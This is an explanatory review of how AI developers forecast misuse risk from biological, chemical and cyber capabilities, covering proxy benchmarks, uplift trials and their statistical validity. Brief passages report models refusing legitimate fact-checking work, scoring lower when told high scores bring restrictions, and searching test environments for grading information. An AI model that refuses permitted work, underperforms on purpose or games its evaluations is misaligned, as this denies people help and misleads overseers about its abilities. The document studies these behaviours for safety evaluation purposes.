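# Predicting which AI systems will enable misuse: capability evaluations and how they are validated

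## What exactly is being predicted, and what would count as being right?

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause serious harm. The cases that worry developers most are biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Before a company releases a new general-purpose model, its staff and often outside testers run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do rather than what it will agree to do. They use the results to predict whether the model would give real help to someone who wants to cause such harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, notes that companies and governments partly base release decisions on these tests.

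Predicting whether an AI system will enable misuse is hard, and checking the prediction is harder. The developer has a finished model, perhaps a few weeks before release, and must predict a harm that has rarely or never happened. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, and as of February 2026 there had been no AI-enabled biological attack. Because testers cannot fit a forecast to past cases, they measure something easier to observe and use it to infer the risk of harm.

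### Four links between a test and a harm

That argument has four links, and the claim "this model enables misuse" means something different at each.

| Link | What the claim means | What would show it right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | The model can do tasks that matter for the harm | Further tests, with other questions, tools and testers |
| A person with the model | People succeed more often with the model than without it | An experiment with a control group |
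| The attempt | Someone with a motive uses the model to try | Records of attempts, including failed and foiled ones |
| The outcome | The attempt succeeds and does damage | Counts of attacks and losses, set against what would have happened anyway |

Most testing before release covers only the model. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, explicitly treats dangerous capability as a potential for harm, because actual harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and which filters act on the output.

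Testing a model alone can overstate or understate what a person can do with it. A model may answer specialist questions well and still be of little use to a novice who does not know what to ask. It may also fail a task on its own because of a small mistake that a human partner would easily fix, which Bengio and colleagues list as one way cyber tests understate risk.

Whether anyone attempts an attack depends mostly on people rather than on the AI model. Transformer points out that US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare, because people with the skill seldom have the motive. The worry is that AI could give the skill to people who already have the motive. How much that matters depends on how many such people there are, which no test of a model can measure.

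An attack can fail at the last step even when the technical work has succeeded. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made enough of the nerve agent sarin to attack the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people. The attack could have killed hundreds, but the group never worked out how to release the sarin effectively. Most biological evaluations test a model's guidance on laboratory work, so they would have little bearing on this kind of failure.

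Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, write the same chain as a product of four factors: the number of people or groups who attack, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Because the factors multiply, modest increases in two of them can produce a large increase in expected damage. In an invented example, ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, give an average of one successful attack per decade. A model that doubles the chance of success raises that to one every five years. If the model also leads twice as many people to try, the rate rises to one every two and a half years. An experiment with volunteers would have detected only the first doubling.

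Murray and colleagues criticize company safety policies for setting limits on capabilities, which are only the source of the risk, and not on the risk itself. The criticism is fair, but companies have a practical reason for doing this. A developer can measure the first two links in a laboratory or an office, but even Murray and colleagues rely on structured expert judgement to estimate the number of attackers.

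### Uplift, and uplift over what

The second link is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task, or a harmless equivalent, with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Uplift can be expressed as the difference between the two success rates or as a risk ratio, which is the rate with the model divided by the rate without it. If 5% of people succeed without the model and 10% succeed with it, the difference is five percentage points and the risk ratio is 2. A rise from 0.5% to 1% also has a ratio of 2, but it adds only one success per 200 attempts. A rise from 50% to 55% is also a five-point difference, but its ratio is just 1.1. Readers therefore need both figures, or the two rates themselves.

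Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend the ratio as the main measure because it has no units and allows comparison across tasks. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, and they propose treating this as a flag for an ability that people did not have before. In small studies, however, an infinite ratio may come from luck. If the true unaided success rate is 5%, a control group of ten people will contain no successes about 60% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues also apply the ratio to scores as well as success rates, but a written plan that earns twice the marks is not necessarily twice as likely to work.

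Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several uses. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no people involved.

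The prediction also depends on what the new model is compared with. People without it still have search engines, textbooks and older models, so comparing it with nothing would credit it with help that was already available. Early sceptics of AI biorisk argued that chatbots could not provide knowledge that a search engine did not already offer. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, replied in Transformer that getting one synthesised answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. An experiment whose control group has internet access can measure how large that difference is for a given task.

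Marginal risk is the added danger over what already exists, and its size depends on the baseline. Murray and colleagues compare against attackers who make little or no use of AI, Vaccaro and colleagues against conventional tools, and some companies against models already on the market. With that last baseline, if five successive releases each raise success rates by a factor of 1.2 over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but together they multiply the rate by about 2.5. Comparison with existing models can therefore help show whether one more release makes things worse, but not how far AI as a whole has changed the danger.

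### Whose harm, by what route, and when to act

The uplift an AI model provides depends on who is using it. A threat model is an explicit account of who would cause the harm, with what resources and by what steps. Each sequence of steps from intent to harm is called a pathway. Most harms have several pathways, and an AI model that is useless on one may help on another. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or enables novices to carry out attacks, so the choice of which attacker to consider can determine an evaluation's result.

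Developers are often vague about which attacker they mean. Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. One policy gave an education level, a time span and a budget, others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and a few didn't describe an attacker. A forecast about an unspecified attacker is difficult to prove wrong because its author can always reply that the evidence concerned a different attacker.

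Even with a clear threat model, testers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon. National laws, the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and the danger of publishing the results all rule this out. Testers instead use a proxy, a safe stand-in for the harmful activity. It may be a proxy benchmark, which is a set of questions or tasks that testers score, or a harmless laboratory procedure such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

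Developers then use the result to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. Many have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have committed to adding these safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give novices meaningful help in making a weapon. Applying a threshold turns a graded, uncertain prediction into a yes or a no, so it matters a lot which answer the developer defaults to when the evidence is unclear. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had reached such a threshold, without claiming that it had.

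### Three ways for a good result to mislead

Take a set of written questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong, on which a new model scores higher than most specialists.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. On a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting, a model may find the right answer by ruling out implausible options, and its score will then overstate its skill. Experiments with people can also measure the wrong thing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of outcome measures that cover only the part of the work that AI makes easier, and of graders who reward fluent or lengthy prose.

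Predictive validity is whether a test's results match a later, more realistic outcome, in this case whether models with higher scores go on to help people more in an actual laboratory. A test that accurately measures troubleshooting will predict little if most people fail for some other reason. Even a test with no biology in it might predict well, because strong models tend to be strong at everything.

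Establishing predictive validity requires results on both the proxy and the target, but here the target is a dangerous task that nobody may carry out. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing proxies against other safe tasks instead. Researchers would rate tasks on 18 features, such as the expertise and materials they need, compute how similar any two tasks are, and check whether uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on similar safe tasks. Proxies that pass could then support claims about similar dangerous tasks. Their detailed protocol requires a correlation of only 0.25, which would leave about 94% of the variation in uplift unexplained, though elsewhere in the paper they suggest a stricter standard, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5. Their worked example uses assumed numbers. Even if safe tasks predicted each other well, it would still be an assumption that they also predict uplift on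 the dangerous task.

External validity is whether a result holds for other people, settings and tasks. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, and found that most recruited whoever was convenient to reach, through partner organisations or social media. Volunteers with a few spare weeks may not represent a committed group with a year. It isn't clear whether their results would overstate or understate what the group could do, since the group may be more persistent but less educated. People also get better at using AI, so a study of last year's users can understate how much the same model helps this year's users.

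### Missed dangers and false alarms

A false negative is a model that the tests cleared but that gives dangerous help, and a false positive is a model that they flagged but that does not. False positives cost money and can keep useful tools from legitimate biologists and security researchers. False negatives may lead to deaths, and if anyone can download the model's weights, the developer cannot take the release back.

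Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science and guard above all against missing a real effect. They ask for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and accept the conventional 5% risk of declaring an effect where there is none. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead sets that risk at 0.5% for new causal claims. With the same number of participants, studies using the stricter threshold would miss more dangerous models. That threshold makes sense for journal findings that are meant to last, but it seems the wrong default for deciding whether to release a model.

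The size of the effect that researchers plan to detect matters as much. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold ratio as an example of the smallest effect of concern. By a standard approximation, a study that counts successes from a 5% base rate needs about 75 people per group to detect a fivefold rise reliably. That study would miss a true doubling, from 5% to 10%, about four times out of five. Detecting the doubling as reliably would take about 700 people per group. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total.

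A result of "no significant uplift" is weak evidence of safety unless the study was large enough to find the uplift that matters. A low score on a test of the model alone is also weak evidence, because testers may have failed at elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools or further training. In some experiments, models also scored lower when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That looks about right for the strongest models, but it goes a little far for the simplest ones, which fail even the easy tasks.

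### Why so few forecasts meet a test

Checking a forecasting method requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and so far there are few forecasts and few outcomes. Large studies with human participants can take months, while new models come out far faster, so only a small number of models have both benchmark scores and a measured uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues would like to use regression to predict uplift from several benchmark scores at once, which requires many more completed trials than benchmarks. Some results are also never published. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, the researchers did not expect to publish three, for security or commercial reasons.

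Real events are even scarcer, at least in biology. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but a loose one. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, three years without one exclude, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. Those three years would be consistent with a forecast that AI had raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, and also with a forecast that AI had changed nothing. There are more cybercrimes to count, but investigators can rarely tell whether an attack succeeded because of AI.

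Safeguards also make it harder to tell whether a forecast was right. When testers flag a model, the developer adds filters and monitoring or restricts access. If no attack follows, the forecast may have been right and the safeguards effective, or it may have been a false alarm, or nobody may have tried. Openly downloadable models come closer to showing what happens without safeguards, because users can remove them. Zhang cites estimates that these models are six months to a year behind the leading closed ones. But developers cannot see how people use downloaded models, and an attack that relied on one might leave no evidence linking it to the model.

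## What do proxy benchmarks show, and what do they miss?

Developers get much of their knowledge of a new model's biological skill from proxy benchmarks, because software can mark them quickly and the scores can be compared across models. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviews biological testing at eight companies. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of the biological evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind.

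### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical problems in virus experiments. Each describes a laboratory situation, usually with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The designers chose troubleshooting because it relies on tacit knowledge, which people learn from lab work or colleagues and rarely write down.

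According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the team building the test recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience (the average was almost six), and 68 of them contributed over 500 questions from their own laboratory work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number of virologists as 57, possibly because it counts contributors differently. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The team removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, and left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

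In the usual format, a question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the company's first openly downloadable model, gives the formula:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of true statements in question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The term in brackets is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise, so a partly correct selection scores 0.

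To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions from the areas in which they considered themselves most expert. About three dozen took part, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, and they averaged 22.1%. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), experts taking tests in this format had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

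The marking rule explains much of the specialists' low score of 22%. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get all seven statements in a question right only 21% of the time. With 89% accuracy on each statement, that rises to 44%. A model can therefore double the experts' score with a much smaller advantage on the individual statements.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and outscored 94% of the virologists on their own selections of questions. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. The following month, Hindustan Times reported scores of 55% to 61% for "the latest models" without naming them.

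SecureBio's July 2026 revision of the VCT has 279 questions, 107 of them without images. Reflection AI tested 13 downloadable models on the 107 questions without images, and the best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts. The table also includes three related SecureBio tests, which cover dangerous human pathogens, routine molecular biology, and rare specialist knowledge. The last of these uses free-form answers.

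| Test | Human reference | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Best of Reflection AI's 13 downloadable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% (full set), 21.1% (revised, text only) | 52.0% (full set) | 56.4% (revised, text only) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 64.7% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% |

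The last three human figures exceed the experts' median or mean. The two model columns come from different test runs and partly from different versions, so a gap of a few points between them means little.

Beating experts on the VCT is a narrower result than it seems, because the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on after review, and SecureBio concluded that single experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. It thinks models do well because their training data contains the views of many specialists. In practice, a virologist would ask colleagues, but the experts in the baseline could not. This limitation matters less for assessing misuse, because a novice working alone lacks the combined advice of many specialists that a model can draw on.

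### WMDP, LAB-Bench and RAND's suite

The other two public benchmarks that companies use most, according to Ho and Berg, are easier and further from laboratory practice. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its designers wanted it to support methods for making models "unlearn" such knowledge. Ho and Berg think many of its questions resemble those in a science quiz. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of scientific reasoning models, notes that several models now match or exceed experts on WMDP's biology questions.

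LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant, for example at reading figures or working with genetic sequences. For ProtocolQA, one of its sections, the question writers put an error into a published laboratory procedure and ask how to fix it. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct version.

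OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a harder version of ProtocolQA, in which OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates. The median scientist scored 42%, and the experts' consensus answers scored 54%. Every model in the comparison scored below both figures. Yet two months earlier, Ho and Berg had described the multiple-choice sections of LAB-Bench as largely saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the top to tell strong models apart. Removing the answer options seems to have lowered models' scores considerably, although the two comparisons did not include all the same models.

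RAND's main contribution is testing many models. It developed automated grading for questions on biosecurity-relevant knowledge, and Ho and Berg count over 30 language models across its analyses. An outside organisation that runs the same tests on many companies' models can make comparisons that a single developer's report cannot provide. But RAND's suite still measures knowledge, and Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it targets practical know-how with viruses.

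### What a low score rules out

According to Ho and Berg, a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little biological risk, while a good score is "highly ambiguous". They treat the tested knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for dangerous help. A model that cannot diagnose a failed experiment cannot coach a novice through one, but even if the model can diagnose it, the novice still has to notice the problem, describe it properly, recognise a bad answer and carry out the remedy by hand.

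A high benchmark score is weaker evidence of danger when many harmless models would get it too. Suppose that one model in ten would really help a novice, and that 95% of those models beat the experts on some benchmark. If only 5% of the other models also beat the experts, a score above expert level raises the probability of real help from 10% to about 68%. If general progress lets 80% of the other models beat the experts, the same score raises the probability only to about 12%. A low score would still be reassuring, with a probability under 3%, but fewer than one in five models would get one.

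All 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the human reference on the pathogen test, and the company's own model, Beam, scored highest at 61%. Reflection AI still assessed Beam's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited". That is defensible because, as the company notes, such tests do not measure laboratory execution or any improvement in what users can do. But if almost every model passes and a pass does not count against release, it's hard to see what the benchmark contributes to the decision to release a model.

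Some evidence suggests that users don't get the full benefit of a model's ability. Hindustan Times reported that novices who took the VCT with help from language models scored 28%, about half the scores it gave for the latest models working alone. The comparison is rough because the models may differ. The first randomised laboratory trial found no significant uplift.

SecureBio anticipated and partly accepts the objection that a novice would not know enough to ask a VCT question. It replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring people to the point where they get stuck, which is where the VCT begins. That seems plausible for a patient person with time to learn, but the VCT cannot test it because its questions already describe the problem clearly.

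A low score on a proxy benchmark is less reassuring than it looks, because the model may have refused questions it could answer. When SecureBio ran the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the model refused over 90% of the questions. With refusals marked as wrong, its score would have been below 10%, compared with the human reference of 31%. On the questions it answered, it scored higher than GPT-5.5. Those few questions may have been unusually easy, but it would have been a serious mistake to read the raw score as a lack of knowledge.

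Expert performance may also be the wrong standard for concluding that a model won't help attackers. The attacker in many threat models is a novice, and a model that knows less than a specialist can still know far more than a novice. A better comparison would be what novices can find with a search engine. The VCT's all-or-nothing marking makes a low score even less reassuring, because a model could get most statements right and give mostly sound advice while scoring about 20%.

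A low VCT score also isn't direct evidence about other pathways, such as those to chemical weapons, or about planning and buying materials. It is good evidence that a model lacks the tested skill, but only if the testers got past refusals and made a serious attempt to draw out the model's ability.

### Format, leaks, ceilings and missing steps

The answer options in a multiple-choice test can inflate a model's score. Free-form questions avoid this but require judgement to mark. Reflection AI used a jury of three language models to mark answers in World-Class Biology, so the jury's mistakes affect the scores.

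Formatting details can also make a score too low. Some models in Reflection AI's tests copied a dollar sign from the answer template in the instructions, so the software treated clear answers as missing. The company noticed and removed the symbol before marking. A tester who missed the problem would have reported lower ability for a reason unrelated to biology.

Leaked questions can make a model look more capable than it is, because it may have seen the answers in training or may find them online during the test. For one virology evaluation, OpenAI used 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio. When models had web access, OpenAI blocked certain websites, ran a classifier to flag cheating and had people review every flagged case.

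The average human baseline was 40% on those 350 questions and 22.1% on the VCT. SecureBio supplied both sets and both concern virology troubleshooting, so "expert level" evidently depends a lot on the choice of questions, people and marking rules. Any claim that a model beats experts should include the experts' score and the conditions under which they worked.

Even newer tests have become saturated. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, only one percentage point, or one question out of 100, separated the five leading models in Reflection AI's comparison. The highest achievable score may also be below 100%, because answer keys contain errors. SecureBio noticed several cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. Once models outperform the people who wrote the key, finding out who is right takes further research or an experiment.

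Proxy benchmarks' largest omission is physical work. Ho and Berg highlight somatic tacit knowledge, which is manual skill learned by doing, and access to a suitable laboratory. Written tests barely measure either, though sceptics of AI biorisk regard both as major obstacles. Ho and Berg think sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of manual skill, because expert discussions of synthetic virology do not treat it as more important than other bottlenecks. They also note that many people already have access to a laboratory. They conclude that existing evaluations don't provide strong evidence that AI lets amateurs build biological weapons, but do make the possibility hard to dismiss.

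Test designers have responded by adding steps. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), by two members of SecureBio's AI team, describes a shift from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it "meaningfully expands" harmful capabilities. One result is ABC-Bench, in which a model works as an agent, writing code and using tools over many steps on tasks such as designing DNA fragments. Reflection AI ran two ABC-Bench tasks, each covering only ten DNA sequences, and nobody ordered or assembled any physical DNA. Agent tests like these cover more of the computer work but none of the laboratory work.

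Critics have found similar weaknesses in AI benchmarks generally. *FUSE* summarises earlier reviews which found that fixed question sets saturate, that benchmarks often depart from accepted design principles, and that assumptions built into a test can cause it to rank systems in the wrong order. For biosecurity, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) announced a literature review that deals mostly with the gap between benchmark measurements and estimates of real-world risk.

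### Measuring three links separately

*FUSE*, developed by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, splits the path to misuse into three steps. A user must find a model that has hazardous knowledge, get it to comply, and receive an answer specific enough to act on. The paper measures each step in chemistry and biology for twelve commercial models.

For knowledge, they used 3,773 multiple-choice questions with four options each and a statistical method called item response theory, which gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

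P = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The 0.25 allows for guessing, so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. Only 304 of the questions covered specifically hazardous material, and the rest covered ordinary science. Scoring the models on only those 304 questions left their ranking much the same.

*FUSE* tested compliance, which it calls defense, with an automated adversary that worked through 298 scenarios, increasing the pressure over five rounds. For severity, the last link, another language model scored answers to 200 open-ended questions from 0 to 100. *FUSE* calculates expected harm as (1 − R) × H, where H is the severity score and R is the share of questions on which the tested model gave no usable answer.

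Knowledge predicted compliance poorly. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge, but their defense scores differed by about 30 points. This supports testing capability and refusal separately, since a knowledge benchmark alone cannot show what a user would receive.

Some of the apparent defense came from outside the models. Three Claude models returned an empty reply in 68% to 79% of turns, probably because a filter in the service had removed the text. *FUSE* counts empty replies as successful refusals. If scenarios with only empty replies scored zero instead, Claude Opus 4.8's score would fall from 99.6 to 23.7. This is a deliberate worst case, but it shows that the test reveals little about the model behind the filter.

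The measure of harm is the least convincing part. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, scored 69.6 for severity, and GPT-5.5 scored 72.8. GPT-3.5-Turbo got only 44% of the chemistry questions right, so it's hard to believe that its answers were nearly as useful as GPT-5.5's. The marking scheme rewarded answers that were complete, practical, achievable with available resources and novel, but did not score correctness separately. Three human experts rated a sample of answers 18 points lower on average than the AI judge did. The researchers use the judge only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

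### Why testers treat a score as a lower bound

Solving a problem once shows that a model can do it, but a model may also fail problems it could solve with better elicitation. Testers therefore treat a score as a lower bound on a model's ability. The bound applies only to the tested task, and it fails if leaked questions, lucky guesses or generous marking push the score above the model's real ability.

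Refusals are usually the first obstacle to measuring capability. SecureBio assessed a version of GPT-5.5 without the usual biological content filter, and the model refused none of the VCT questions. On one ABC-Bench task, however, it refused part or all of the task in 23% of attempts, though it typically still submitted a partly correct answer. Scoring every refusal as zero would have understated what a user could get from the model, while dropping refused questions can inflate the score of a model that declines the hard ones. It is sensible to report the score both ways, along with the refusal rate.

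The choice between those two methods can change which model looks most capable. The company LatchBio tested 22 combinations of model and surrounding software on 111 problems that involved working out biosecurity-relevant function from real biological data. Claude Opus 5 led on one measure with 50.3%, but Grok 4.6 led with 44.1% when refusals counted as failures. Models can also refuse for reasons unrelated to danger. When Turner tried to use AI agents to check the facts in his own literature review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject.

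LatchBio's results varied substantially with the software around the model, so a developer who tests only a plain chat version may underestimate what users with better software will achieve. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, includes a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert virologist, plan first and list non-obvious observations before answering. The testers also ran two parts of LAB-Bench with and without tools, allowing up to five tool calls per question.

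More computation also helps, through either longer reasoning or repeated attempts. On an ABC-Bench task about getting past the checks on DNA orders, Beam averaged 27.9% per attempt, but the best of three attempts averaged 51.6%. An attacker could benefit from that difference only if they can tell which attempt is best. When software can check the result immediately, as it can for some computer tasks, repeated attempts are nearly as good as higher skill. But a novice with three conflicting pieces of laboratory advice may have no way to choose between them.

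Further training is the strongest form of elicitation, and it matters most for downloadable models because anyone with the weights can do it. OpenAI tried to measure its effect before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It trained the model to be as capable as it could make it in biology and cyberattacks, as a determined attacker might after release. OpenAI reported that even this version did not reach the "High" capability level in its safety policy.

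Worst-case fine-tuning gives a much better basis for reassurance than testing the model as released, because it includes changes that users can make. OpenAI's engineers are probably better at training models than most attackers, so the result may overstate what a typical attacker could achieve. But it is still a lower bound on what the model could be trained to do, because it reflects one team's methods, data and effort at one time, and a downloaded model stays available as methods improve.

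The lower bound is less informative if a model can recognise a test or perform below its ability. In Reflection AI's ABC-Bench runs, several models wrote about how their work would probably be marked. Beam and Inkling 1T searched their working environments the most for information about the evaluation. None of the searches found anything useful, and GLM-5.2 got a perfect score on the DNA design task with almost no such behaviour. These records show attention to marking, which is different from deliberate underperformance. Training a model on the tested task may expose some hidden ability, but a developer can't assume it exposes all of it.

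## How is human uplift measured in a controlled trial?

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people do a task, whereas a benchmark tests the model alone. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, give everyone the same harmless task and compare the results. People who choose to use AI probably differ from those who don't, and random assignment evens out most of those differences if the trial is large enough.

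*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which the research group Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Active Site gave 77 volunteers access to language models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. The volunteers worked by themselves for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a volunteer completed the three core tasks, and 5.2% of the group with models did so, compared with 6.6% of the control group.

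### The attacker and the stand-in task

Researchers have to decide what kind of attacker the volunteers represent before recruiting them. Zhang proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Researchers would fix this profile before the evaluation, much as medical researchers fix an analysis plan before a drug trial.

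By these attributes, Active Site's volunteers represent a rather unusual attacker. They worked alone and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, yet they had free use of a fully equipped laboratory and its supplies. Half came from biological subjects, so a "novice" here is new to laboratory work but may know a fair amount of biology. A real beginner would first have to find a laboratory and buy materials, and the trial can't show whether AI helps with those steps because it left them out.

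An attacker's motivation is harder to imitate. Active Site paid volunteers by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, but hourly pay doesn't select for people as determined as someone planning an attack. More determined volunteers might persist until the model became useful, or they might succeed without it.

The stand-in task can be a written plan, a computer exercise or laboratory work. Written plans cost little to collect, but someone has to judge whether they would work. Computer exercises are easier to score. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used them with two groups of novices. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with a science background and some programming experience worked on longer coding tasks. These studies take their tasks from existing benchmarks, so they share the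 benchmarks' weaknesses. Laboratory work tests manual skill, which the other formats don't, but it costs more and limits researchers to a few tasks.

The choice of task can bias the measured uplift in either direction. If AI helps with planning but hardly at all with manual work, a written task will overstate uplift on the whole job. A laboratory task with detailed instructions may understate it, because the instructions already provide the planning help that AI would give. Active Site gave its volunteers goals but no instructions, and made them pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. It also kept the tasks biologically separate for safety, so passing all three core tasks did not show that a volunteer could carry one project from start to finish.

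### What the control group may use

Active Site let its control group use search engines, videos, online textbooks and public databases because attackers already have internet access. The organisers blocked language models, including the AI summaries in search results, on the devices and the network. Both groups could read discussion forums but not post on them, and neither could use email or messaging.

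Banning participants from asking other people for help isolates the effect of the model, but it is unrealistic because an attacker could ask a stranger on a forum a disguised question. If human help can replace AI help, the ban makes the model look more useful than it is. Researchers could instead allow both groups every realistic tool and give only one group the model. That would be closer to real conditions, but the group without the model could still get AI help indirectly, from a stranger who uses a chatbot to answer.

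Control participants who secretly use AI are a serious problem for uplift trials. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug themselves, whereas anyone can open a chatbot at home. If a model raises success from 5% to 15%, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it and benefits just as much, the control group's rate rises to 7% and the measured risk ratio falls from 3 to about 2.1. Researchers can lend out locked-down laptops, keep the groups apart, or offer an amnesty at the end so that people admit to cheating. In Active Site's exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group reported occasional use of AI. Excluding them didn't change any conclusion, though others may have used AI without reporting it.

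Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the model does the task alone. If the model alone does as well as the volunteers who use it, they may only be passing on its answers. This condition works for written and computer tasks, but for laboratory work it would require robots.

### Safeguards and practice with AI

A trial with safeguards on estimates what an ordinary user could get from the product, while one with safeguards off comes closer to what someone could get after bypassing them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, recommends testing models both ways. Active Site used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests. For predicting misuse, this seems the better choice if researchers can run only one version, because a null result with the filters on might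 only mean that the filters worked at the time. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that models with safeguards sometimes score higher, possibly because the extra training that stops a model from refusing also makes it less capable.

Volunteers also need to know how to use the model. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift now but succeed after six months of learning about AI. Researchers can select experienced users, train everyone, or divide people by experience before assigning them to groups. Without training, a trial may understate what a practised attacker could do. Training that uses examples from the task itself may teach the task and raise success in both groups.

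Active Site gave everyone four hours of general training before assigning them to groups, so the training could not create a difference between the groups. The training was short compared with the 156 hours of scheduled laboratory sessions. Use of the models varied from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture, although a model can analyze a photograph of an experiment. Heavier users did no better on the one task for which Hong and colleagues could check this. However, the amount of use wasn't randomly assigned, and people who are struggling may ask more questions.

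Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that safety studies often confuse how well people use AI today with how well they will use the same model in a few years, after much more practice. A trial with ordinary volunteers measures the first. The second matters more for deciding whether to release a model that anyone can download.

### Outcomes, blinding and pre-registration

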